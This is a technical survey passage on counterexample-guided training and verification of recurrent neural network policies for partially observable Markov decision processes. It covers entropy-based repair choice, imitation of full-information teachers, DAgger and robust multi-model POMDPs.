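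With $p = 1/2$ in the running example, the probability of ending in $f$ is 3/4 from $u$ and 1/2 from $v$. If $\lambda' = 0.1$, both states are critical, and so is $f$. Both decisions on blue are critical too, because "down" leads from $u$ to $f$ and "up" leads from $v$ to $f$. Neither action is safe on blue, which suggests that two states look alike but need different actions. However, a decision counts as critical if it has any positive probability of entering a critical state, so if the agent sometimes slips, even an action that enters one once in a thousand tries is included.

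The 2021 loop uses pairs of a memory node and a state, because a controller may handle a state well in one node and badly in another. The set of critical pairs is a much looser counterexample than a critical subsystem, and it doesn't prove the violation on its own. The pairs also aren't weighted by how often runs visit them, so a pair that one run in a million reaches counts as much as the initial pair. Carr and colleagues note that critical states and decisions can remain even when the controller meets the specification. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015), in *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes*, are more selective. They use a measure of importance and learn small decision trees that describe the choices needed to reach an error.

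The threshold $\lambda'$ is also unspecified. The 2019 paper doesn't define the function, and the 2021 paper doesn't give a number. The threshold can't be derived from the specification either, because in both sets of experiments the researchers left $\lambda$ open and looked for the highest probability they could reach. A reader therefore can't reconstruct which pairs counted as critical. This matters for choosing a repair because the entropy test averages over these pairs.

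### Multiplying the model by the task

For tasks with several stages, the state of the world and the memory node don't fully describe the situation. For example, a robot may have to visit a place $G_1$ and then a place $G_2$, with a corridor between them. The right direction in the corridor depends on whether the robot has already been to $G_1$.

The automaton for the formula tracks this in its state $q$, which might be "nothing visited", "$G_1$ visited" or "done". The product of the POMDP and the automaton has states $\langle s, q\rangle$, and both parts update at every step. Carr and colleagues use deterministic Rabin automata. Such an automaton accepts an infinite run if, for at least one pair of sets $(L_i, K_i)$ from a given list, the run keeps returning to $L_i$ and eventually stops visiting $K_i$. This condition can express tasks such as patrolling two places forever without hitting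 an obstacle.

If the 2021 loop builds this product before it generates training data, each critical item is a triple of a memory node, a state and an automaton state. The automaton state records the stage of the task at which things go wrong, so new training runs can start from that stage.

Without the product, the diagnosis can be misleading. Suppose every run starts at $G_1$ and the controller always turns towards $G_2$ in the corridor, which is correct. The model checker still gives the corridor a value of 0, because it treats the corridor as the start of a new task, and from there this controller would never visit $G_1$. If the controller failed elsewhere for an unrelated reason, the corridor would count as critical and the loop would collect training data for a problem that doesn't exist. In the product, only the corridor combined with "nothing visited" has value 0, and no run reaches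 that combination.

Carr and colleagues also point out that a policy network uses the same hidden state to infer where it is and to remember how far the task has progressed, which makes it harder to tell how to improve the network. The product separates location from task progress in the diagnosis, but the agent still can't see $q$ and has to infer it.

They compared the loop with and without the product. In the slippery delivery task, the agent must keep moving back and forth between two places without hitting an obstacle, and the result is a probability. In the plain delivery task, the result is the expected number of steps, so lower is better.

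| Task and grid | Result without product | Result with product | Seconds without | Seconds with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery delivery, 4×4 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 180 | 201 |
| Slippery delivery, 5×5 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 213 | 355 |
| Slippery delivery, 10×10 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 281 | 651 |
| Delivery, 4×4 | 6.04 | 6.01 | 94 | 120 |
| Delivery, 5×5 | 8.13 | 8.04 | 150 | 180 |
| Delivery, 10×10 | 18.13 | 18.10 | 348 | 400 |

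The largest gain is on the smallest slippery grid, where the belief-based tool PRISM-POMDP reached 0.90. The product made no clear difference in the navigation task, as one would expect, because that task has a single stage in which the agent only has to avoid collisions until it arrives. Carr and colleagues report about 150% extra computation time, but their results show increases of 11% to 132% for the two delivery tasks. They may have meant that the product version takes about one and a half times as long. Each result seems to come from a single extraction, so differences of one or two hundredths don't mean much.

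### The entropy test

After a failed check, the 2021 loop has to decide between controller refinement and retraining. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) still presents this choice as the last of the loop's three key steps. Carr and colleagues make it with a number between 0 and 1. For a distribution $\mu$ over the set $A$ of actions, the normalised entropy is

$$\mathcal{H}(\mu) = -\sum_{a \in A} \mu(a) \log_{|A|} \mu(a).$$

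The base of the logarithm makes the maximum 1 whatever the number of actions. The test takes the average over the set $C$ of critical pairs:

$$H(C) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{\langle s, n\rangle \in C} \mathcal{H}\big(\alpha(n, O(s))\big).$$

If $H(C)$ is greater than a threshold $\eta$, the procedure retrains the network. If $H(C) \le \eta$ and the memory parameter $B$ is below its bound, it raises $B$ by one and extracts again. Once $B$ has reached the bound, it always retrains. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* uses $\eta = 0.5$ in its worked example and, unless stated otherwise, a bound of 8. The outline in the preprint mistakenly reverses the rule, adding memory when entropy is high, but the preprint's introduction and technical section agree with the version given here.

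The controller receives $O(s)$, not $s$, so critical pairs with the same node and observation contribute the same term to the average. If 200 critical pairs share a node and an observation, their distribution is counted 200 times, while an observation that matches only one critical state hardly affects the average.

Carr and colleagues tested the link between scarce data and high entropy. They fixed $B$ at 1, 2 or 3, ignored the entropy test and repeatedly retrained on data from the counterexamples. On a navigation task, a slippery delivery task and RockSample (a benchmark in which a rover decides which rocks are worth drilling), entropy fell as the number of training sequences grew. Controllers with more memory tended to have higher entropy when there were few sequences, but had lower entropy when there were many.

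These results support the claim that a lack of data causes high entropy. The rule relies on the converse, that high entropy indicates a lack of data, and the comparison between memory sizes is evidence against this. When the network has plenty of data, a controller with little memory has higher entropy than one with more memory, so adding memory would lower the entropy. A further weakness is that the plot, according to the preprint's caption, shows the entropy of the entire controller, while the rule uses the entropy over the critical pairs.

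### Where the rule picks the wrong repair

In Carr and colleagues' example, a one-node controller that always goes up, the rule leads to the right repair. The cases below and the analysis based on them are this report's own. They show that the outcome depends on how extraction compresses the network into one node.

Suppose the network has learned the running example perfectly, so that it goes up on the first blue and down on the second. A one-node controller can't reproduce this. If extraction averages the network's choices over the two histories, the controller goes up with probability 1/2. Its success probability is 1/4 from $u$ and 1/2 from $v$. Both pairs are critical and have entropy 1, so the rule leads to retraining. But the network is already perfect, so retraining can at best leave it unchanged. The next extraction then gives the same controller with the same entropy, and the procedure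 keeps retraining until it reaches the cap on rounds, even though one more node would have solved the problem immediately.

If extraction instead copies the network's behavior at a single hidden state, such as the one after the first blue, the controller always goes up. The entropy is 0, and the rule correctly adds memory.

Something close to averaging can happen in the 2021 method, which rounds hidden states to codes. Suppose two hidden states share a code. If the autoencoder minimises the squared error, the best reconstruction of both is their mean. The last layer computes the log-odds of "up" against "down" as a linear function of the hidden state. If the two states give confident but opposite choices, with log-odds of $+k$ and $-k$, the log-odds at their mean are 0, so each action has probability 1/2. Even $B = 1$ allows three codes, so this needn't happen in the running example, but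 a larger model can easily require remembering more situations than there are codes.

High entropy can also come from the training data. The paper's version of the example has five states and a random start, and Carr and colleagues list three sample sequences from the full-information teacher. The teacher can see which state it starts in, so it begins with "up" in two sequences and "down" in the third. A network trained on these sequences goes up on the first blue with probability 0.67. The normalised entropy of that choice is about 0.92, so if extraction copied it into the single node, the rule would lead to retraining, even though the example is meant to show when to add memory. More sequences from the same teacher would not remove the uncertainty, because the start states look alike to the network.

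The rule makes the opposite mistake when the network is confidently wrong. If the network goes up after every history, every controller extracted from it does too, however many nodes the controller has. The success probability and the entropy are both 0, so the rule adds memory. Starting from $B = 1$ with a bound of 8, the procedure extracts and checks seven more controllers, none better than the first, before the bound forces retraining.

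This second mistake is less serious. It wastes time, but the cap on rounds applies only to retraining, so adding memory doesn't reduce how much retraining the network can get. Because the procedure never lowers $B$, however, it may have to check larger chains than necessary from then on. The procedure has no similar safeguard for a well-trained network that needs more memory, because it never raises $B$ in response to unsuccessful retraining, however many rounds fail. One could add such a limit, for instance by raising $B$ whenever two retraining rounds in a row bring no improvement.

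How often the first mistake occurs depends on the number of actions. The running example has two, so an even split between them has entropy 1. The grid benchmarks have four, so an even split between two actions has entropy $\log_4 2 = 0.5$. This is not above the threshold, so the rule correctly adds memory. With four actions, the rule makes this mistake only if the merged histories call for three or more different actions. An even split between three has entropy 0.79. With the ten actions of a mid-sized RockSample problem, an even split has entropy 0.30 between two actions and still below 0.5 between three.

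The same arithmetic makes it harder to detect insufficient training. In one benchmark, the agent has to reach the top right corner of a grid it can't see. Once the network has learned never to go left or down, the controller's entropy can't exceed 0.5, even if its choice between up and right is arbitrary. So a fixed threshold of 0.5 means different things in different models.

### Comparing the controller with its network

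Querying the policy network can show where the controller's uncertainty comes from. Take a critical pair with node $n$ and observation $z$, and let $h_1, \dots, h_m$ be recorded histories that lead to this node and observation. Let $\mu_i$ be the network's distribution over actions after $h_i$. If the controller's choice $\alpha$ is the average of these distributions, then

$$G = \mathcal{H}(\alpha) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \mathcal{H}(\mu_i)$$

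is never negative, and it is 0 only if the network acts identically after all the histories. $G$ is the part of the controller's entropy that comes from merging histories, and the rest is the network's own uncertainty. For the perfect network with an averaging controller, $G = 1 - 0 = 1$, so the controller lacks memory. For an untrained network that always picks at random, $G = 1 - 1 = 0$, so the network lacks training. The 2021 rule can't separate these two cases because the controller is the same in both.

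Comparing entropies doesn't help when the controller copies a single hidden state. A perfect network and a network that always goes up both have entropy 0, and so do the one-node controllers copied from them. What differs is the choice after the second blue. It is therefore better to compare the actions directly, for example with the average distance

$$D = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \frac12 \sum_{a \in A} |\mu_i(a) - \alpha(a)|.$$

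The table applies both measures to the one-node controllers of the running example, giving the two blue histories equal weight.

| Network | Controller | Controller's entropy | Network's entropy | $D$ | 2021 rule | Repair needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Averages the two choices | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | Retrain | Add memory |
| Perfect | Copies the first choice | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | Add memory | Add memory |
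| Always goes up | Always goes up | 0 | 0 | 0 | Add memory | Retrain |
| Picks at random | Picks at random | 1 | 1 | 0 | Retrain | Retrain |

The 2021 rule is right in two of the four cases, while a rule that adds memory when $D$ is large and retrains when $D$ is small is right in all four. The second rule requires little extra computation, only some simulated runs and one pass through the network for each.

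A large $D$ does not always mean that copying the network's choices more faithfully would help. The histories have to come from runs of the controller, because those are the runs that fail, and a bad controller can lead the network into situations that did not occur in training. The network's choices there may be no better than the controller's. Some disagreements are also harmless.

Simulating the network itself can catch some of these errors. In the four cases, the network's own success probability is 1, 1, 0 and 1/4. If the network succeeds often enough and the controller doesn't, extraction has lost something and more memory is the natural repair. If the network fails too, it needs more training, whatever else is wrong. With 400 runs, the standard error of the estimated success probability is at most 0.025. Choosing a repair doesn't require proof, because the next controller still has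 to pass the model checker. The 2021 procedure always retrains once $B$ reaches its bound, but if the network already succeeds in simulation, that would be a reason to raise the bound instead.

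## Generating training data from failing states

When the entropy test leads to retraining, Carr and colleagues generate new sequences of observations and actions for the policy network to imitate. They do this much as they did for the first data set, but they change where the runs start and how the sampling policy acts.

### A teacher that sees the state

For the first data set, the full-information teacher is a policy that Storm computes for the underlying MDP to satisfy the specification. Value iteration finds such a policy efficiently, even for millions of states, by repeatedly updating each state's value from its successors' values.

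In the 2021 version, each of the teacher's runs begins in a state drawn uniformly from those where the agent might start, and ends at a dead end or a maximum length. In 2019, Carr and colleagues drew the first state from the whole model. The network then learns to predict the teacher's actions without access to the states. The training penalty is $-\log \mu(a)$, where $\mu(a)$ is the probability the network assigns to the teacher's action.

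Carr and colleagues used about 1,500 samples for the four-by-four navigation grid and about a million for the thirty-by-thirty grid. They drew the million samples from a ten-by-ten grid with the same observations and actions. The network predicted the teacher with an accuracy between 0.84 and 0.90 on all five grid sizes they report. Some of the remaining error may be unavoidable, because the history doesn't always reveal which state the teacher saw.

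They call this approach QMDP, after a planning heuristic that also pretends the state is visible. QMDP computes the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action in each state of the underlying MDP, then averages over the agent's belief $b$:

$$Q_a(b) = \sum_{s} b(s)\, Q(s,a).$$

The QMDP heuristic picks the action with the highest average. Suppose the agent in the running example sees blue and believes it is in $u$ with probability 0.6 and in $v$ with probability 0.4. The averages are 0.6 for "up" and 0.4 for "down", so QMDP always goes up. A network trained to imitate the teacher's runs from the same mixture of states goes up only 60% of the time, because that is how often the teacher did.

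Carr and colleagues chose the method for its simplicity and acknowledge that it is suboptimal. They only need a good first guess.

### Redistributing the choices at one observation

After a failed check, a linear program changes the sampling policy at the observations where the controller does badly. Take a requirement that the agent succeed with probability at least $\lambda$, and let $p^*(s')$ be the success probability that the model checker found from state $s'$. For an observation $z$, the program looks for new action probabilities $x_a$:

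$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & t\\
\text{subject to}\quad & t \le \sum_{a} x_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, p^*(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ with } O(s) = z,\\
& \sum_a x_a = 1, \qquad x_a \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The right-hand side of the first constraint is the chance of success if the agent uses the new probabilities for one step and then follows the old controller. The program maximizes the smallest of these chances among all states that look like $z$.

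In the running example with $p = 1/2$, the checked values are $p^*(u) = 1/4$, $p^*(v) = 1/2$, $p^*(g) = 1$ and $p^*(f) = 0$. Let $x$ be the new probability of "up" on blue. From $u$, going up leads to $v$, so the one-step chance is $x/2$. From $v$, only "down" reaches the goal, so the chance is $1 - x$. The smaller of the two is largest where they are equal:

$$\frac{x}{2} = 1 - x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = \frac23, \qquad t = \frac13.$$

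The program therefore chooses "up" with probability 2/3, which gives a predicted success probability of 1/3 from both states. The old values were 1/4 for $u$ and 1/2 for $v$, so $u$ appears to improve while $v$ gets worse. But the prediction for $u$ uses the old value of $v$. The new choice lowers that value to 1/3, so the true success probability from $u$ is only 2/9.

This is the solution of a game in which an opponent picks the hidden state. It is also the best the agent can do under the least favourable belief, here 2/3 on $u$ and 1/3 on $v$, where both actions succeed with probability 1/3. The solution does not depend on how often each state occurs, so even if 99 out of 100 blue observations came from $v$, the program would still go up two times out of three and usually fail.

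The 2019 paper by Carr and colleagues mixes two sign conventions. It defines critical states for a requirement that a bad event have probability at most $\lambda$, so $p^*$ is the probability of the bad event, but its program maximises the smallest value. Suppose only one state has a given observation, and its two actions lead to the bad event with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. As written, the program picks the action with probability 0.9. The paper also treats an objective value of zero as success, which makes sense only if the program minimises the largest probability of the bad event. That form is right for an "at most" requirement, while the program above is right for an "at least" requirement.

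The 2021 paper leaves two details open. Its formula takes the minimum over all states with the observation, but its flowchart uses critical states only. The formula also uses one value per state, although the check returns a value for every pair of state and memory node.

The new probabilities then replace the old ones in the sampling policy. Two states that look alike now get the same distribution over actions, so the network can copy the choice without access to the state. Carr and colleagues describe this as gradually introducing dependence on observations. But the choice depends only on the latest observation, so these runs can't teach the network to use its memory. In the running example, the agent should go up on the first blue and down on the second, but the new sampling policy goes up with probability 2/3 on both.

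### Why the starting points matter

The teacher's runs cover only states that the teacher visits. Once the network makes a mistake, it may reach a state that isn't in its training data, where it is more likely to make another.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe a policy trained to imitate an expert at the video game Super Mario Bros. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the training data contained no examples of Mario standing right against one. The learned policy often got stuck against obstacles, and adding more runs by the expert didn't help.

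For a run of $T$ steps with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$ and let $\pi^*$ be the expert. If the learner disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert meets, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon.$$

With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the extra cost can be as high as 100, the same as failing at every step. The bound is tight in that the extra cost does grow quadratically on some problems.

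Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects data where the learner goes. In each round, the current policy acts and the expert provides the action it would have taken in every state visited. DAgger adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains the next policy on the whole collection. After roughly $uT$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, at least one of the trained policies satisfies

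$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can worsen performance if the expert takes over afterwards, and $\epsilon_N$ is the average error, over the data from all $N$ rounds, of the best single policy the learner could have chosen in hindsight. The proof relies on regret, the difference between the average loss of the successive policies and the loss of that best policy. DAgger's regret tends to 0 as training continues, and the constant term shrinks with it. This form of the bound assumes unlimited runs in each round and a strongly convex loss, but the training loss of a recurrent network generally isn't strongly convex.

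In a kart-racing game, the policy trained with DAgger stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. The policy trained only on the expert's laps didn't improve with more data, because most of the laps were alike.

DAgger's advantage is smaller for a reachability requirement, where a failed run counts as 1 in total however long it lasts. Plain imitation already has a bound of $T\epsilon$ in this case, because the learner departs from the expert with probability at most $T\epsilon$ and a departure adds at most 1 to the total. DAgger's bound improves on this only if $u$ is well below 1, meaning the expert can usually rescue a run after a wrong action. In the running example $u = 1$, because one wrong action leads straight to $f$.

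Like DAgger, the training loop generates data from states where the learner fails, but it finds them with a model checker instead of sampled runs. The checker examines every pair the controller can reach, so it finds failures that occur once in a million runs, which DAgger would probably miss. These failures matter because a policy with a low average error can still make a fatal mistake. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023), which combines DAgger with formal methods, recommends comparing policies by their simulated rewards for the same reason.

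However, DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply to the loop. The loop's sampling policy acts from the critical state onward, so the new data doesn't cover states that the network would reach by making further mistakes. The sampling policy also changes from round to round, while DAgger's expert stays the same.

Hidden states create a further problem. The 2021 procedure draws a critical pair and starts a new run from its state, but Carr and colleagues don't describe giving the network the history that led there. In the running example, a run that starts in $v$ produces the sequence (blue, down, $g$). The network can't distinguish the start of this run from the start of an ordinary one, where the right action is "up". If half of the new runs start in $u$ and half in $v$, and the teacher acts in all of them, a network trained only on this data goes up on the first blue with probability 1/2. It therefore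 succeeds from $u$ with probability 1/2, even though every recorded action was correct for the state the teacher saw.

The procedure could avoid this by recording the controller's run up to the critical pair and letting the teacher continue from there. The sequence would be (blue, up, blue, down, $g$), so the policy would learn the right action for that history. The problem is smaller in the 2019 version with handwritten memory, because its sequences include the memory node alongside each observation.

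### Actions the teacher never takes

DAgger's bound is useful only if $\epsilon_N$ is small, so Ross and colleagues assume that, whatever situations arise, some policy available to the learner imitates the expert well in them. Their Mario expert was a planner with full access to the game's internal state. The assumption can hold even though this expert knew more than the learner, because the screen shows most of what matters for the next action.

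RockSample violates the assumption. Before the rover drills a rock, it can use the action "check" to get a noisy reading of the rock's quality. The full-information teacher already knows which rocks are good, so it has no reason to check. Carr and colleagues report that the action never appears in the training data.

Counterexamples can't add the checking action to the training data. However many critical states the model checker finds, a full-information teacher starting from any of them still has access to the quality of every rock, so it has no reason to check one. The linear program also fails to find the action. A check leaves the rover and the rocks unchanged, and helps only by letting the rover act differently afterwards. Because the program holds later behavior fixed, it assigns checking no value unless the controller already uses readings well. A network trained without any readings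 has had no chance to learn how to use them.

Carr and colleagues' patch makes the agent check the closest rock with some probability while generating data. They describe the patch as far from optimal, and even with it, their controllers scored below the planner pomdpSolve's on all three RockSample sizes. On the largest, the best controller at the lowest memory setting drilled nothing and drove straight to the exit, which Carr and colleagues say was because it could not remember which rocks were worth drilling.

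### The imitation gap

The same failure can occur whenever a teacher knows something the student can't see. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "imitation gap" for the difference between the teacher's policy and the policy the student learns from it.

In one of their examples, an agent faces four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a code that the agent has to find by trial and error. One of the other three, chosen at random in each run, gives a reward of 2, and the remaining two give −2 each. A teacher that knows which door gives 2 opens it immediately. A student that imitates the teacher learns to choose among the three uncoded doors at random, for an average return of $-2/3$. It never learns to work on the code, which would give a return of 1. Further training by reinforcement learning then starts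 from a worse position than it would without imitation, because the agent must first unlearn opening the other doors.

Weihs and colleagues prove that a student with no other restrictions learns the average of the teacher's choices over the states it can't tell apart:

$$\pi^{\text{student}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi^{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s) \;\big|\; \text{the student observes } o\big],$$

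where $o$ can include the whole history. Working at the same time, Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, reached the same result and measured how much damage the averaging can do in two small gridworlds. Each step costs 2, the goal pays 20 and a hazard costs 100. In Frozen Lake, the agent can't see the weak ice and should walk around the lake. In Tiger Door, it should first press a button that reveals where the goal is.

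| Task | Teacher that sees the state | Best policy without seeing it | Student that imitates the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 10.66 | 4 | −26.6 |
| Tiger Door | 6 | 2 | −54 |

In both cases, the student walks straight ahead like its teacher, but without knowing where the danger is. Pressing the button in Tiger Door is like checking a rock in RockSample in that the teacher doesn't need to do either.

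Warrington and colleagues call a problem identifiable if the student can exactly reproduce the choices of every optimal full-information teacher. They show that imitating any of these teachers then leads to an optimal policy, provided the network is expressive enough and training is exact. If even a small disagreement remains, the student's reward can be arbitrarily low. The running example is identifiable when every run starts in $u$, because the history then reveals the state. It is no longer identifiable if new runs start in $v$ without the preceding history, so the counterexample step can create an imitation gap in a problem that had none.

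Averaging also explains what the student can learn from the RockSample patch. Suppose a rock is equally likely to be good or bad, readings are correct 90% of the time, and the teacher drills whenever the rock under the rover is good. After one good reading, the rock is good with probability 0.9, so the student drills with probability 0.9. The forced checks teach the student to respond to readings, although it still drills 10% of the time after a bad reading. But they can't teach it when a check is worthwhile, because the rate of checks in the data doesn't depend on the rover's uncertainty.

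### Changing the teacher or relying on it less

Warrington and colleagues' solution, A2D, trains the teacher along with the student. The student imitates the teacher in the situations the student reaches, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the teacher to increase the reward of the policy that results from imitating it. In Frozen Lake, the teacher learns to walk around the lake, even though it can see the ice, because a student that copies this route avoids the danger. A2D found the best policy in both gridworlds, using about as many steps as reinforcement learning needs when the state is visible.

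Like A2D, the loop's linear program changes the sampling policy to suit an agent that can't see the state. But it looks one step ahead and makes the same choice for every history that ends in the same observation, whereas A2D accounts for the reward of whole runs and can use a window of recent observations and actions.

The method of Weihs and colleagues, ADVISOR, keeps the teacher fixed and changes how much the student relies on it. An auxiliary network learns purely by imitation from the student's observations. Where it reproduces the teacher's action well, the student mostly imitates, and elsewhere it mostly learns from rewards. The loss in state $s$ is

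$$w(s)\,L_{\text{imitation}}(s) + \big(1 - w(s)\big)\,L_{\text{reward}}(s),$$

with a weight $w(s)$ near 1 when the auxiliary network is close to the teacher and near 0 when it is far away. At an unchecked rock, the teacher's decision to drill is unpredictable for the student, so the reward takes over and the rover can discover checking by exploration. The weight may be misleading where the teacher's path is predictable but useful information lies off it, because the student then keeps imitating and has little reason to make a detour.

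ADVISOR would be easier to add to the loop than A2D, since Storm's policy is a fixed teacher. *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) points out that A2D needs a teacher it can modify and train. That paper's method also uses a fixed teacher, and it avoids the delay in ADVISOR while the auxiliary network learns.

Another approach uses the hidden state to judge actions rather than choose them. In an actor-critic method, one network acts and another, the critic, estimates how good the actions are. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) describes giving the state only to the critic, which isn't needed once training ends. In its experiments, imitating a full-information expert with DAgger learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower performance than this method.

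The critic needs more than the state as input, because the value of an action also depends on what the agent knows. For example, checking a rock is worth more to a rover that hasn't checked it yet, and the state alone doesn't record whether it has. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) therefore uses both the state and the agent's memory of its observations to estimate an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average choice. The policy itself uses only the memory.

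How much a teacher helps also depends on how well the history reveals the state. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) measure this with the decodability error, which is 1 minus the highest probability in the agent's belief, averaged over runs. They prove that an agent that draws a state from its exact belief and takes the teacher's action for that state loses at most twice the sum of these errors over the run. In the running example, the error is 0 at every step when the run starts in $u$. In RockSample with four rocks, each equally likely to be good or bad, the rover's initial belief gives each combination a probability of 1/16, so the error starts at 15/16 and the bound is useless. Imitation can still work well when the error is large.

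In three simulated walking and running tasks, Song and colleagues found that imitation became less competitive with reinforcement learning as they added random noise to the movements. The teacher trained for the exact target environment wasn't always the best one to imitate, and training the teacher with extra noise sometimes helped. The slippery delivery task would be a natural place to try this in the loop, because Storm could compute the teacher for a model with more slipping than the real one.

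### Reinforcement learning from failing states

Carr and colleagues suggest starting reinforcement-learning episodes from states drawn uniformly from the critical set, an alternative that needs no teacher. The network would then train more where the controller fails, and it could learn to check rocks if checking led to higher rewards.

Gros and colleagues tested a similar idea, called "DSMC evaluation stages", on fully observed tasks. Deep statistical model checking (DSMC) simulates an MDP with the network choosing every action and estimates the probability that a property holds, with a statistical bound on the error (*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, 2023). An evaluation stage interrupts training to find regions of the state space where the policy performs poorly, and training then gives these regions more weight. The loop could use the exact check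 to find such regions instead, but it would find where the extracted controller performs poorly, which may differ from where the network does.

The start state contains everything the network needs in a fully observed task, but in a POMDP the network also needs the history. A POMDP episode would therefore have to begin by feeding the network a recorded history that leads to the critical pair, so that its hidden state matches the situation. Otherwise the network would be trained to act from $v$ with no memory, which never happens in a real run.

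Reinforcement learning also has to find the useful actions by exploration. In the door example, an agent that tries digits at random has almost no chance of entering a long code. Exploration is easier in RockSample, because a single check followed by the right decision to drill already earns a reward. Lexpop uses reinforcement learning without a full-information teacher, so it avoids the teacher's blind spot.

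### Keeping what already works

Retraining on failing states can damage behavior that was already good, because the network uses the same weights for all histories. In the earlier example, a perfect network has a one-node controller that averages its choices, so $p = 1/2$ and the entropy test wrongly leads to retraining. The linear program then produces runs that go up with probability 2/3 on every blue. If the network trains only on these runs until it matches them, it no longer acts differently on the first and second blue.

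DAgger protects against forgetting by training on all the data collected so far. Carr and colleagues describe retraining on the new sequences, but their plots show a growing number of samples, so it isn't clear whether they keep the old data. Keeping it would help here but wouldn't fully solve the problem. With 100 old runs from $u$ with the perfect teacher and 100 new runs, half from $u$ and half from $v$, the combined data contains "up" in 5/6 of the cases on the first blue and "down" in 5/6 of the cases on the second. A network that matches these proportions succeeds from $u$ with probability $25/36 \approx 0.69$, compared with 1 before retraining. The old and new data pair the same histories with conflicting actions, which DAgger avoids by using a fixed expert.

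Too much data from one failure can also crowd out other situations. In the Mario experiments by Ross and colleagues, the learner travelled slightly farther on average (3,030 instead of 2,980) when the expert took over some of the time in early rounds. They suggest that without these takeovers, the learner collected too many examples of being stuck in the same place. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes a rule for choosing where to start reinforcement-learning episodes that balances exploring new start states against exploiting known ones. It notes that starting near states with high scores can also help.

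Concentrating on hard cases doesn't always cause forgetting. In *Where It Breaks* (2026), a study of a vision-language agent that plays Pac-Man, training switched mainly to the hardest of seven stages, with a few samples from the sixth and none from the fourth and fifth. Out of 96 attempts each, completions rose from 57 to 78 on the hardest stage, from 91 to 96 on the fourth and from 83 to 96 on the fifth. Only the third stage got worse, by one completion. But the stages belong to the same game and probably require many of the same skills, so training on one can help with the others, whereas the two blue states in the running example need opposite actions.

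The loop can at least detect forgetting that affects the extracted controller, because every check covers the whole induced Markov chain, including the parts where the controller used to work. If retraining makes the controller worse, the procedure can return to the best one it has verified. It would also have to save the weights before each retraining round to be able to restore the network's earlier behavior.

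## Using worst-case models as counterexamples

Carr and colleagues' loop assumes that the engineer knows every transition probability in the POMDP. In practice, these numbers often come from limited data, imprecise sensors or expert judgment. If the probability that a robot's wheels slip could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, a proof that assumes 0.2 may not hold at 0.4.

The controller must meet the requirement on every model that might be the true one, so a single model on which it falls short is a counterexample. A single failing run is not enough, because the requirement is a bound on a probability. A failed check therefore returns a model, and training continues on that model.

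### Two ways to describe the uncertainty

A robust POMDP gives an interval for each uncertain transition probability, so it contains infinitely many models. A hidden-model POMDP contains a finite list. In both cases the robust value of a policy $\pi$ is its value on the worst model in the set. With $J_i(\pi)$ for the success probability or expected reward on model $i$, the robust value on a finite list is

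$$\mathcal{J}(\pi) = \min_i J_i(\pi),$$

and for costs the minimum becomes a maximum.

Probabilities given as intervals usually vary independently. The slip probability can be 0.4 in one cell and 0.1 in the next, even if the real cause is a wet floor that affects both. This independence, called rectangularity, makes computation much easier. A finite list of models can keep such probabilities tied together. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Environment POMDPs* that algorithms for robust POMDPs typically rely on rectangularity and often let the model change at every step, which can make them too cautious for a finite list. Their example is a set of models from experts who disagree about how to protect an endangered bird species.

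Bovy and colleagues also prove that picking a model from the list is equivalent to picking a hidden initial state. They add the model's index to the state, where it never changes and the agent can't see it directly. The agent may still work out the index from its observations, so it now uses its memory to identify the model as well as the state.

### When two models call for opposite actions

Suppose the agent chooses once between left and right, and sees the same observation in two possible models. In model L, left earns 1 and right earns 0. In model R, left earns 0 and right earns 1. A policy that goes left with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $p$ in L and $1-p$ in R.

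Training only on the latest worst-case model never converges. If the first round trains on L, the policy learns $p = 1$. The worst model is then R, so the next round produces $p = 0$, which makes L the worst model again. Every policy in this sequence has robust value 0.

Training on the plain average doesn't help either, because

$$\tfrac12\, p + \tfrac12 (1-p) = \tfrac12$$

for every $p$. All mixtures look equally good, and training may end at $p = 1$ as easily as anywhere else. Only the worst-case objective, $\min(p, 1-p)$, singles out the even mixture $p = 1/2$, which is worth 1/2 in both models.

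The flipping is less severe if training takes only a small step before looking for the worst model again. With steps of 0.1, $p$ moves from 0.83 to 0.73, 0.63, 0.53 and 0.43, and then alternates between the last two values. It never reaches 1/2, but the best policy along the way has robust value 0.47.

The example also shows why robust policies may have to randomise. For a single POMDP with a fixed number of steps, some deterministic policy is always optimal. This is no longer true with $n$ models, but *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves that a random choice among at most $n$ deterministic policies is enough. In one of the paper's examples, which has four actions, an even mix of the two actions that are each best in one model guarantees 0.5. An even mix of the other two guarantees 0.75, but neither is best in either model,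 so full training on one model at a time would never find them.

### Pessimistic iterative planning

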